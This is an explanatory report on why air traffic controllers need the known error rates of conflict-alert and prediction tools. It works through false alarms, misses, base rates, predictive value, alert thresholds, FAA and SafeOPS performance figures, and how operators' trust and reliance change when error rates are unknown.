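# Known error bounds of automated decision-support systems, and why controllers need to know them

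## What is a design error bound, and who says controllers should know it?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart, and much of their software helps them do it. Some programs project each flight's path and warn when two paths come too close. Others propose new routes around storms or crowded airspace. These are decision-support tools, which alert, predict or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Because they predict from imperfect data, they are sometimes wrong even when nothing in them has broken. Developers can measure how often this happens and how large the errors are. Since at least the 1990s, researchers and regulators have been considering whether controllers should have those figures too.

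Suppose a conflict-detection tool warns a controller that in two minutes two aircraft will be less than five nautical miles apart, the minimum separation in her high-altitude airspace. Before she turns one of them, she would like to know how likely the alert is to be real and how far off the predicted distance might be. She also needs to know how likely the tool is to have missed conflicts between other aircraft. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), published by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes a 2008 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The study estimated that a controller needs at least twenty seconds to recognise an alert, decide, radio the pilot and see the aircraft respond. The median time before a control instruction was about 88 seconds, which suggests that controllers often wait to see how a situation develops.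 Waiting is sensible if most alerts come to nothing but dangerous otherwise, so a controller who waits is relying on some estimate of the tool's error, even if nobody has given her one.

A few terms make her questions precise. A *false alarm* is an alert when there is no real conflict, and a *miss* is a real conflict that the tool does not flag. The *error rate* is the share of cases in which the tool's output is wrong. It is best given separately for misses and false alarms, since they do different kinds of harm. The *base rate* is how often conflicts occur among the pairs of aircraft the tool examines. *Predictive value* is the probability that an alert is correct or, when the tool gives no alert, that there is no conflict. *Look-ahead time* is how far ahead the tool predicts, which is two minutes in her case.

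Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts that a West African centre's system produced over eleven months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false, so on those counts an alert had less than a one per cent chance of being real. The counts don't measure how many conflicts the system missed, because a list of alerts leaves out any conflict that didn't raise one.

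A *design error bound* is the stated limit on how often or how far a tool errs when it works as designed under stated conditions. To use invented numbers, a bound for a controller's tool might be that it misses no more than one real conflict in a hundred at two minutes' look-ahead, for aircraft in level flight with normal radar coverage. Another might be that the predicted gap at closest approach is within a mile of the true gap in 95 per cent of cases. Each figure applies only under its stated conditions, so a bound for level flight doesn't cover two aircraft in a climb. The phrase is a description, not a standard term; FAA authors mostly write of "reliability" and IFATCA of "limitations". "Bound" is also slightly too strong a word for many such figures, which are averages over a set of test cases and guarantee nothing about the next one.

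### Errors, failures and faults

The designer of a conflict-alert tool has to choose how small the predicted gap between two aircraft must be before the tool raises an alert. Suppose the designer picks five miles. If wind or a late turn makes the prediction slightly wrong, a pair predicted to pass at 5.5 miles could pass at 4.8 with no alert. A seven-mile threshold would have caught that pair, but it would also have flagged many others that were going to pass harmlessly at six. As long as the predictions are inexact, no threshold eliminates both missed conflicts and false alarms. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of the agency's Human Factors Design Standard, warns designers that a system built to minimise misses at all costs will probably produce frequent false alarms, and that users tend to ignore or switch off alarms that are seldom true.

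An error within the design bound differs from a *failure*, in which the tool stops working, and from a *fault*, which is a mistake in the software, such as a line of code that treats a descending aircraft as a climbing one. Each calls for a different response. When the tool fails, the controller takes over by hand. When it has a fault, an engineer has to find and repair it. An error within the design bound leaves nothing to repair, so the controller can only expect it and allow for it when deciding how much to rely on the tool's output.

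Real cases are harder to classify. The FAA uses the words loosely (the "fault management" part of its standard is about noticing and recovering from failures), and it points out that a wrong conflict prediction may come from bad radar data or from the algorithm that combines the data. The controller may see the same false alert in either case. The West African figure is ambiguous in the same way. Diack and colleagues traced the false alerts to a combination of causes, some of them technical, so 313 in 315 is the rate for the whole installation as it ran that year and is little evidence of what its designers intended.

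People also disagree about whether a wrong output that follows from a chosen threshold counts as an error. One can argue that the tool met its specification when it gave no alert for the pair at 4.8 miles. Its designer weighed misses against false alarms and accepted some of each, so calling the miss an error blames the machine for the designer's decision. IFATCA comes close to this position in its guidance on new technology, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). It argues that people build technology and people use it, so dividing failures into human and technical makes no sense. All of them are human, and the remaining task is to apportion responsibility. The opposing view, which is usual in the statistics of alarms, counts any mismatch between the output and what happened as an error, whatever the reason. On that view the tool erred, because the two aircraft lost separation without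 an alert.

Nuisance alerts make the argument harder to settle. In the FAA study that IFATCA describes, controllers had already acted before the alert in 67 per cent of situations. The tool's projection may have been sound in those cases, but if the controller's turn removes the conflict, the alert will count as false in a crude tally made afterwards. An alert that is a nuisance to one controller may also be a necessary warning to another. The same paper describes an approach control unit that switched off its short-term conflict alert because the technicians could not adjust it for different separation minima. This case is on the border between an error and a fault, because the system may well have been computing correctly but against the wrong distance.

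The broad meaning of "error" is more useful to someone who has to act on the output, provided that whoever states the error rate also states what they counted. In this sense, a miss counts as an error even if the designer foresaw it, and calling it a "design" error means that nobody made a mistake.

### Who asks for disclosure

In 1998 a panel of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, reported on automation in air traffic control. The FAA cites that report as the source for item 3.9.2 of the 2003 standard. The item's heading, "Inform users of the probability of a true alarm", calls for a predictive value, but the text below it calls only for teaching users that false alarms are inevitable, "particularly when base rates are low". A training officer could comply in one sentence without giving a number, and the item does not mention misses.

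Other items in the standard come closer to what the controller needs. The FAA recommends training that helps users "calibrate their trust", so that they have an adequate idea of how reliable the automation is under specific conditions. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how well the tool performs. Trust is an attitude, whereas *reliance* is what the operator does with the output. The FAA also recommends that users learn the conditions in which a tool may be unreliable and those in which it does well. The standard uses "should" for all of this advice, but "shall" for the rule that designers make failures unambiguously obvious to the user. It therefore requires notice of a breakdown but only recommends knowledge of ordinary error, although a controller will presumably meet ordinary error far more often.

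The same panel's work provides a reason to want more than that. The FAA relies on the 1998 report for the principle that, in tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. The principle leaves the choice with a person and assumes she can judge the suggestion, which seems hard to do without some idea of how often such suggestions are wrong.

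The clearest request for disclosure is more recent. Zingale and Woroch (2019), in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, advise designers to tell users about the "reliability or certainty" of a tool's recommendations and to explain, on the main display and in training, when the recommendations are more and less reliable. Without this information, they argue, users are likely to distrust the tool once they meet situations where its recommendations do not seem useful, and trust is easier to break than to build. Their wording conflates a tool's reliability over many cases with the certainty of the recommendation now on the screen.

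The FAA's human factors branch in Atlantic City produced the handbook to guide the design of new air traffic tools and the training for them. In an August 2019 briefing, the FAA (2019) said the handbook's main readers were human factors specialists and systems engineers in its acquisition programmes, including the people who write requirements and training courses. An error bound reaches controllers only if those readers act on the handbook's advice, and Zingale and Woroch found that the existing training materials they reviewed did not typically include it.

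The evidence behind Zingale and Woroch's guidelines is respectable but thin. They drew on published research, experiments in which novices rerouted simulated traffic, a review of training courses, and interviews with six volunteers from workshops that more than 400 traffic managers and other staff had attended. They acknowledge that research on these tools in air traffic control is not extensive, and offer the guidelines as the best available. Some of the guidelines are very specific, such as a threshold of 70 per cent reliability for showing a recommendation at all. According to a notice at the front of the document, none of them is FAA certification policy.

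The FAA has since sponsored work that brings controllers in earlier. The *Signal Design Handbook* (2025) provides a structured interview and a scoring sheet to help controllers and engineers specify an alarm together. The project team tried the method on a microburst alarm, which warns of a sudden violent downdraught, and on an alarm for aircraft that leave their expected path. A controller who has helped to specify an alarm will know something about its purpose, but she will still need somebody to measure how often it is wrong.

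The controllers' own federation, IFATCA, does not press hard for these figures in its recent papers on new technology. Chapter 3 of its 2024 guidance is a long list of the challenges that artificial intelligence brings to European air traffic management, drawn from fieldwork, official documents and the research literature, but it includes no demand that controllers know a tool's designed error. The nearest items are a call for rules that define the "operating limits" of the AI and the operator, and a remark that controllers will need new mental models of how a system works, "how it fails, why it fails". A later chapter comes closer, with a recommendation that developers make it a top priority to tell users the limitations of their data and models, though they could do this without giving any numbers.

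At its 2026 conference, IFATCA argued in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) that trust has to be earned, partly through "transparency about limitations", and that controllers cannot reasonably bear full responsibility for the errors of opaque automation when they have no influence over its design, validation or "performance envelopes". A performance envelope, the range within which a system performs as intended, is very nearly a design error bound. But IFATCA objects that controllers cannot influence it, and does not ask that they be told what it is. The summary list of points in IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) covers testing, certification, training and who is in control, but not error rates.

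The federation's formal policy on conflict-detection tools, as IFATCA quoted it in 2025, is that nuisance and false alerts "shall be kept to an absolute minimum". This calls for less error but doesn't require that the amount of error be known. Taken literally, it is also risky, because the surest way to avoid false alerts is to have no alerts, and the sentence doesn't mention missed conflicts. Another policy holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they had no means of checking. That may hint at why the federation has not asked for numbers, since a controller who knew that her tool missed one conflict in fifty would find it harder to argue that it had misled her. IFATCA does not make this argument, though, and there may be a more ordinary reason it has not asked.

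The case for disclosure rests on two claims that need testing: that unknown error damages trust, and that it prevents sensible modification. The 2019 handbook makes the first claim explicitly, warning that controllers will give up on a tool after a few useless recommendations. The 2003 standard raises the opposite concern, that users start out believing automation is perfect and designers must correct them. The same controller might trust a tool too much one year and too little the next. The second claim follows from the trade-off in setting alarm thresholds. If controllers complain of too many alarms, an engineer might narrow the setting from seven miles to five, which reduces the alarms. But if nobody knew how many real conflicts the tool was missing before the change, nobody can tell how many more it misses now.

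## How is an error rate worked out, and what does it say about a single alert?

The controller with the two-minute alert wanted to know how far off the predicted distance might be, and how likely the conflict was to be real. Engineers can answer the first question by comparing the tool's predicted positions with the positions the aircraft reached. The answer to the second depends on that error, on where the designer set the alert threshold, and on how rare conflicts are. Unsourced figures in the worked examples are illustrative, and all miles are nautical miles.

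### How prediction error grows

A conflict tool predicts an aircraft's future position from its present position, the wind along its route, its rate of climb or descent, and its crew's intentions. It has to estimate the last three. Mercer, Bienert and colleagues, in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, call the resulting predictions "informed guesses". They ran a NASA simulation in which controllers worked with deliberately flawed predictions, so they had to specify the size of each kind of error.

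Wind is the easiest to work through. An aircraft's speed over the ground is its speed through the air plus any tailwind or minus any headwind. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, so if the forecast tailwind is wrong by 15 knots, the predicted position drifts from the true one by 0.25 nautical miles a minute. The error is half a nautical mile after two minutes and five nautical miles after 20, which is the separation minimum in the controller's airspace. Mercer and colleagues took 10 knots as a realistic forecast error (as a root-mean-square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors) and also tried 20 and 30, so a forecast that is wrong by 15 knots is poor but plausible.

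The drift is this steady only if the wind error keeps the same size and direction the whole way. Errors that vary along the route partly cancel. Two aircraft on the same track through the same air also drift together, so the predicted gap between them is more accurate than the predicted gap between aircraft whose tracks cross.

Aircraft performance mostly affects height. In an example from the NASA simulation, the ground software predicts that an aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet will start down 100 miles before a point that it must cross at 12,000 feet. The aircraft's own computer calculates that it needs 110 miles, so it starts down ten miles earlier. If it descends steadily, it will be about 2,000 feet below its predicted height when it reaches the software's predicted starting point, and controllers normally need only 1,000 feet between aircraft. In the simulation condition that the researchers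 called realistic, 27 per cent of aircraft needed a distance ten per cent longer or shorter than the software predicted.

Errors of intent can be larger than either. Suppose a controller tells a pilot by radio to slow from 280 knots to 240 and doesn't type the instruction into the system. The software goes on predicting at the old speed, and the error grows by two-thirds of a mile a minute, reaching five miles in seven and a half minutes. The software corrects its prediction only as new position reports show the aircraft falling behind. Humm and Abate (2022) describe a vertical version in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*. Some short-term alerts extend an aircraft's present path in a straight line, so a flight climbing to level off safely beneath another sets off a false alarm.

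All of these errors grow with look-ahead time, and tools differ greatly in how far ahead they look. Humm and Abate give typical figures of one to two minutes for a short-term conflict alert, up to five to eight minutes for tools that help a controller check an instruction, and up to 20 or 30 minutes for planning tools. Over those times, the same 15-knot wind error produces drifts of up to half a mile, up to two miles, and between five and seven and a half miles, respectively. An error figure is therefore nearly useless without its look-ahead time, and a controller's experience with two-minute alerts is a poor guide to how far to trust a 20-minute one.

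### From a predicted gap to a chance of conflict

Suppose the tool predicts that two aircraft will pass eight miles apart where the minimum is five. Whether the three-mile margin is enough depends on the spread of the tool's errors, which statisticians measure by the *standard deviation*. If the errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68 per cent of them are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95 per cent are smaller than two. A bound like the earlier one, "within a mile of the true gap in 95 per cent of cases", therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a mile.

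To find the chance of a violation, count the gap as positive if the first aircraft passes in front of the second and negative if it passes behind. Separation is lost if the true gap falls anywhere between −5 and +5 miles. With a predicted gap of 8 and a standard deviation of σ, the probability is

P(violation) = Φ((5 − 8)/σ) − Φ((−5 − 8)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The second term removes the cases in which the prediction is so wrong that the aircraft pass safely on the other side. It matters only when σ is large. The table gives the results for this pair and for another pair with a predicted gap of three miles.

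| Predicted gap | σ = 1 mile | σ = 3 miles | σ = 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 miles | 0.1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 miles | 98% | 74% | 54% |

In the first row, the controller sees "8 miles" on her screen in all three columns, but the chance of a violation is about two hundred times as high in the last column as in the first. As the errors get bigger, a predicted safe passage becomes less safe and a predicted conflict, shown in the second row, becomes less certain. When the errors reach six miles, the chances of a violation in the two rows are not very different. A controller who knows only the predicted gap can't tell which column applies.

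The calculation assumes a bell curve, and that assumption supports the 0.1 per cent figure least well. If nobody types an instruction into the tool, its prediction can be wrong by many miles, and such errors are probably more common than a bell curve fitted to ordinary wind errors would allow. The example also ignores height. The result also depends on how engineers measure σ. They should collect cases in which the tool predicted a gap of about eight miles and record the true gap. If they instead start from cases with a known true gap and record the tool's predictions, they get the spread of predictions around the truth. To turn that into a chance of conflict, they also need to know how common each true gap is.

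### Threshold and base rate

Most alerting tools either raise an alert or stay silent, depending on a threshold set by the designer, and don't display a probability. A tool's detection rate is the share of real conflicts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs that it flags.

Suppose a tool with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are heading for a conflict. It flags 90 of the 100 conflicts and 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless pairs, which is 495. The controller receives 585 alerts, of which 90, or 15 per cent, are real. The tool still classified 9,495 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, so its maker can truthfully describe it as 95 per cent accurate.

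The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the base rate, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

predictive value of an alert = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here, the proportion of alerts that are correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15 per cent, so the other 85 per cent are false. The 5 per cent false alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs that trigger an alert, but it is easily misread as the share of alerts that are false. The absence of an alert is much more informative than all those false alerts might suggest. Of the 9,415 pairs the tool does not flag, only ten are in conflict, or about one in 940, compared with one in 100 among all pairs.

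The share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the base rate. If the same tool were used where one pair in ten is in conflict, two-thirds of its alerts would be real. If only one pair in a thousand were in conflict, fewer than 2 per cent would be. The FAA standard warns about low base rates for this reason.

A designer can raise the predictive value by making the threshold stricter, but the tool will then miss more conflicts. How many more depends on how well the tool separates conflicts from harmless pairs. The next table takes the tool above as its middle row and assumes that the tool's evidence of conflict follows two bell curves of equal width, one for real conflicts and one for harmless pairs.

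| Threshold | Conflicts caught (of 100) | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 184 | 30% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |

Going from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 31 false alerts for each extra conflict caught, and going from the middle to the loose one adds 99.

The FAA has measured its Conflict Probe in this way. The probe is part of the system that US controllers use for high-altitude traffic, and it predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. FAA engineers took recorded traffic from the Washington centre, shifted flights in time to create enough conflicts, and ran the probe on about 17,000 encounters in which two aircraft came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. On its existing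 settings, the probe detected about 92 per cent of the conflicts and judged about 92 per cent of all encounters correctly, yet only 10.5 per cent of its alerts were true. The engineers then tried 30 combinations of new settings and software changes. In the best results, the probe judged 96.4 per cent of encounters correctly and 19.8 per cent of its alerts were true. False alerts fell from about nine for every true one to about four, while detection stayed at about 91 per cent.

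These rates imply that about one encounter in a hundred was a real conflict, much as in the invented example. A program that never raised an alert would therefore have been right about 99 per cent of the time. It would have been more accurate than the improved probe, even though it would have missed every conflict.

Accuracy also depends on which encounters the engineers choose to count. Most of the probe's correct answers were for harmless pairs that it rightly did not flag, some of them more than 20 miles apart and too distant to concern any controller. When Rein and colleagues gave no credit for such answers, the probe's best "reliability" fell from 0.96 to 0.19, although the probe itself had not changed. The predictive value is not affected by these pairs because it is worked out from alerts alone, but it does depend on what counts as a conflict. Under the strict definition, an alert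 for two aircraft that pass at 5.1 miles is false. The engineers also tried a graded definition, in which a near miss of that kind counts as partly a conflict, and the best predictive value rose from 20 to 35 per cent. The probe almost never failed to flag a conflict at all, so the engineers counted an alert that came too late as a miss.

Rein and colleagues thought the predictive value the most promising figure for controllers, because it can be restated as a ratio of false alerts to true ones, which anyone can understand. People seem to respond to something like it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often obeyed alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms were true, and trusted the absence of an alarm more when it more often meant that conditions were safe.

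### When is the chance high enough to act?

Suppose the controller has her probability. She still has to decide whether 15 per cent is a reason to turn an aircraft. Let C_F be the cost of acting when there was no conflict, in extra fuel, delay and radio time, and let C_M be the cost of failing to act when there was one. If the probability of a conflict is p, then acting wastes (1 − p)C_F on average, and doing nothing costs pC_M on average. She should act when the second is larger:

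pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed conflict and a needless turn were equally bad, the controller would act when the probability of a conflict was above 50 per cent. If a missed conflict is 19 times as bad, she should act when the probability is above 1/20, or 5 per cent.

Under the 5 per cent rule, the controller should leave the pair with a predicted gap of eight miles alone if the tool's standard deviation is one mile, because the chance of a violation is 0.1 per cent. If the standard deviation is three miles, the chance is 16 per cent and she should turn one of them. The display and the consequences of each choice are the same in both cases, so the right decision depends entirely on the size of the tool's error. This is the strongest practical reason to know the design error bound, and it doesn't depend on trust.

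The rule also means that a tool whose alerts are mostly false may deserve a response every time. An alert that is real 15 per cent of the time is worth acting on whenever a miss does more than five and a half times as much harm as a needless turn, and few controllers would rate the harm from a loss of separation lower than that. "Crying wolf" describes how people come to ignore such a tool, but it does not prove that they are right to do so.

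Designers use a version of the same rule when they set a threshold, whether or not they write it down. A designer who moves the tool in the table from the middle setting to the loose one accepts 99 more false alerts for each extra conflict caught. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alert. Controllers might put the ratio at 30 and so want the strict setting. The two sides could then argue about "too many alarms" without noticing that they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alert.

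The derivation assumes that a turn always removes the conflict and never creates a new one. It treats a necessary turn as no added burden, since the controller would have had to make it anyway. It also omits the option of looking more closely. A glance at the radar picture is far less of a burden than a turn, so a much smaller probability of conflict can justify it, although several hundred glances a day take considerable effort.

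The rule's most serious omission is that it treats the choice as one between acting now and not acting at all, although a prediction made 20 minutes ahead will improve. In the wind example, the remaining drift halves if the controller waits ten minutes. A 16 per cent chance of conflict 20 minutes ahead is therefore a good reason to keep watching the pair, but with two minutes to go it is a reason to turn one of them. Pilots seem to accept this. Zingale and Woroch cite an experiment by Thomas, Wickens and Rantanen (2003) with cockpit conflict alerts, in which pilots tolerated false alerts more readily if the display showed the time left before the predicted conflict. They understood that an early alert was more likely to be false.

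### A tool that predicts missed approaches

In a go-around, a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away to try again. The tower controller may then have to keep the aircraft clear of another that has just taken off. SafeOPS, a European research project, built a machine-learning tool to predict go-arounds, and Humm and Abate report how its first version performed on data from two airports. The project team gave the model 32 facts about each flight, its approach and the weather, up to when the aircraft was four miles from the runway. They compared nine kinds of model and kept the one that did best at both airports.

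Machine-learning researchers call the predictive value of an alert *precision* and the detection rate *recall*. Go-arounds are rarer than the conflicts in the earlier examples, at about 35 per 10,000 approaches.

| Per 10,000 approaches | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 91% |
| Recall | 43% | 21% |
| Go-arounds predicted | 15 | 7 |
| Go-arounds missed | 20 | 28 |
| False alerts | 2 | 1 |

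The Conflict Probe caught nine conflicts in ten, but most of its alerts were false. The SafeOPS model had the opposite balance of errors. When it predicted a go-around, it was right nine times in ten, but it missed more than half of the go-arounds at one airport and nearly four-fifths at the other. Even when the base rate is low, most of a tool's alerts will be true if it alerts only on overwhelming evidence, but it will miss many of the events that gave less warning.

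Again, none of this is visible in the accuracy figure. At Airport 1 the model classified 99.8 per cent of approaches correctly, but a program that predicted a landing every time would have been correct for 99.65 per cent of them.

A tower controller would need to treat the tool's alerts and its silence very differently. An alert raises the chance of a go-around from about 0.35 per cent to 90 per cent, which is ample reason to hold a departing aircraft. Silence lowers the chance only slightly, to about 0.20 per cent at Airport 1 and 0.28 per cent at Airport 2. The tool's silence is correct over 99.7 per cent of the time at both airports, but almost entirely because nearly every aircraft lands. A controller who stopped watching the approach because of that figure would be making a bad mistake.

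Humm and Abate attribute the misses to several limitations. This was the project's first model, and it received a position report roughly every ten seconds and a weather report only every 20 minutes. Its data also contained nothing that could predict a go-around ordered by the controller. A looser threshold would have detected more go-arounds, but whether the project should have used one depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If a surprise go-around is far worse than a departure held unnecessarily, the strict threshold is hard to defend. The answer is less clear at a busy airport, where every held departure delays the ones behind it.

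They also ask what "80%" on a display would mean to a controller, compared with 85 or 99. The cost rule partly answers this. The difference between two probabilities matters only if her threshold for acting lies between them. If she would hold a departure at a 5 per cent chance of a go-around, she would also hold it at 80, 85 or 99, so only differences around 5 per cent would affect her decision.

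### Is there a minimum worth having?

An agency that buys a tool has to ask whether controllers would do better without it. One long-standing answer is that a tool should be right at least 70 per cent of the time. This figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which drew 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 0.70 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), and below that point an aid was more likely to harm performance than help.

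Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise because the FAA wanted to know whether the Conflict Probe was good enough to put on the controller's main radar display. They objected that the original scored studies by statistical significance, which depends on the number of participants, so a small experiment could score 0 despite a large effect. They also objected that several of the 16 studies had no proper comparison with unaided work. They kept nine of the studies, added three, and measured the size of each effect instead of its significance. Across 34 comparisons, their fitted line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor hurts, at a reliability of 0.65. This is close to the original estimate, but the interval around it, from 0.39 to 0.72, is too wide to confirm that estimate. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

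The crossing point is also based on little evidence. All the harmful effects in the new analysis came from two studies by one research group, using similar tasks. Without those two studies there is no crossing point, because the aids in the other ten never made people perform worse on average. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. One that was right 67 per cent of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, while one that was right 60 per cent of the time, with frequent false alarms, greatly harmed performance in a simulated flying task. Only one of the 12 studies dealt with air traffic control. It found that an aid with 67 per cent reliability made almost no difference to certified controllers, and one with 75 per cent reliability gave a moderate benefit.

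The FAA's 2019 handbook includes the same 70 per cent threshold in its guidelines, and Zingale and Woroch support it with two other studies. In one, by Trapsilawati and colleagues (2015), advice on resolving conflicts was better than no advice even when it worked only 80 per cent of the time. The other, by Dixon and Wickens (2006), concerned unmanned aircraft, and the handbook cites it for the claim that alerts are useful if they are at least 70 to 75 per cent accurate. But the Dixon and Wickens study is also one of the two in which Rein and colleagues found harmful effects. They calculated that the aid did harm at 64 per cent reliability and gave no measurable benefit at 80 per cent. The FAA's human factors branch produced both the 2012 analysis and the handbook, yet the guideline includes no confidence interval and no warning about how few studies support it.

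The 70 per cent figure may do no great harm as a rough warning against bad tools, but it fails as a test because "reliable" can mean several things. For a tool that recommends a new route, it might mean that seven recommendations in ten are good, which is a sensible measure. For a conflict alert, it could mean overall accuracy, but a program that never alerts would easily pass that test. It could also mean the share of alerts that are true. The SafeOPS model would pass on that measure even though it misses most go-arounds, and the Conflict Probe would fail badly even though it catches nine conflicts in ten.

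Even with an agreed definition, the right minimum would depend on the base rate and on how much harm misses and false alerts do. The tool described earlier catches 90 conflicts in 100 and gives 495 false alerts. If a controller working alone would have caught 80 of those 90 in time, the tool adds only ten catches, with nearly 50 false alerts for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than an interruption. For a novice who would have caught only 40 of the 90, the tool adds 50 catches, with about ten false alerts for each. Rein and colleagues suggest that skill may matter in this way. Most of the people in their 12 studies were not experts in the task and had plenty of room to improve, whereas experienced controllers already perform so well that an aid with 80 or even 90 per cent reliability might make them worse.

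## What do operators do when they do not know the error rate?

A controller without error figures still has to decide how to respond to each alert. Under the cost rule, she should act when the probability of a conflict is above a threshold, but she can only guess that probability. If she guesses too high, she will follow the tool when she should have checked or overruled it (*over-reliance*). If she guesses too low, she will ignore a tool that would have improved her decisions (*under-reliance*). Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these misuse and disuse, and many later researchers use their terms.

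Controllers can over-rely on a tool's silence as well as on its alerts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. A controller can also trust the same tool too much in one respect and too little in another. The SafeOPS go-around model, for example, gave reliable alerts but missed most go-arounds. A controller who has heard only that the tool is good may relax whenever it is silent. If its first alert then turns out to be false, she may stop acting on its alerts, even though they are generally reliable.

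A controller who has not yet used a tool has to guess its error rate from what other people say or how the tool looks. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) describes a model by Lee and See (2004) in which a new user's trust depends partly on the system's reputation, gossip and features of its interface. Once the controller has used the tool, her own experience matters most.

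### Trust before and after the first errors

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, although they had no evidence for this. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

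One plausible reason is that a user who expects a machine to be right barely notices its correct answers but remembers the wrong ones. Without an error rate, the students couldn't tell whether the mistakes they saw were normal or a sign that the aid was broken. Someone who knows that an aid is wrong on one slide in ten should not be alarmed by two mistakes in the first 20.

The students kept more of their trust in the aid and relied on it more if the researchers explained why it might err, even when this was not warranted. The explanation was that the aid looked for human-like shapes, and the shading of a tree can resemble one. This gave a cause for the errors but no frequency. It would have been equally true of an aid that mistook shading for a person on one slide in a hundred and of one that did so on one in three, so it gave the students a reason to forgive mistakes without helping them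 judge how many to expect. Such an explanation could still help someone who can recognise the risky cases and check those more carefully.

The participants were students with no particular skill at the task and little at stake. The experiments still directly support the 2019 FAA handbook's warning that users will turn against a tool after a few bad recommendations. They also show that regaining users' trust is a poor test of whether an explanation has worked.

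### Why matching the aid's accuracy costs accuracy

Wiegmann (2002), in *Agreeing with Automated Diagnostic Aids*, studied people who used an aid without knowing that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Some nearly always agreed with it. Others agreed about as often as it was right, which is called *probability matching*.

Matching sounds reasonable, since an aid that is wrong one time in five seems to call for disagreement one time in five. Suppose that each case has two possible diagnoses and that the user has no information of his own. If he always agrees, he is right 80 per cent of the time. If he agrees in a random 80 per cent of cases, he is right when he accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one:

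0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%

In 100 cases he overrules the aid 20 times. By chance, about 16 of those 20 answers were correct and four were wrong, so he spoils 16 good answers in order to rescue four. More generally, if the aid is right with probability r and he agrees at random with probability a, his accuracy is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If r is above one half, this rises steadily with a, so a user with no other information should always agree.

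A user with their own information can do better than the aid. If ten of the 20 answers they overrule are wrong, they correct ten errors and introduce ten, so their accuracy is back to 80 per cent, the same as the aid's. Overruling the aid therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. With more than two possible diagnoses, the proportion must be higher, because the user may replace one wrong answer with another.

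Matching would do far more harm with rare events. In the invented conflict tool, 15 per cent of the alerts were real. A controller who matched that rate by acting on a random 15 per cent of the alerts would respond to only 13 or 14 of the 90 real conflicts the tool flagged. Under the cost rule, she would probably respond to every alert.

Not knowing the error rate does not fully explain the matchers' losses. To match the aid's accuracy, they must have learned roughly how accurate it was, but they used that knowledge badly. The people who nearly always agreed did better with this aid, but their agreement alone does not show that their trust was calibrated. If they would have agreed just as readily with an aid that was right 55 per cent of the time, their success depended on happening to have a more accurate one.

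### Why experience is a slow teacher

The controller might hope to learn her tool's error rate on the job. Suppose she has seen it handle n cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

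If a system makes no errors in n cases, the upper limit on its true error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent. After 300, it could be as high as 1 per cent. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

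Staff need much longer to learn about misses, because only real conflicts can reveal them. If one pair of aircraft in a hundred is heading for a conflict, 300,000 pairs will include 3,000 conflicts. At the West African centre, reviewers found only two real conflicts in eleven months of alerts. If those were the only conflicts there, staff would need nearly 70 years to collect the 150 conflicts without a miss that rule out a miss rate above one in fifty.

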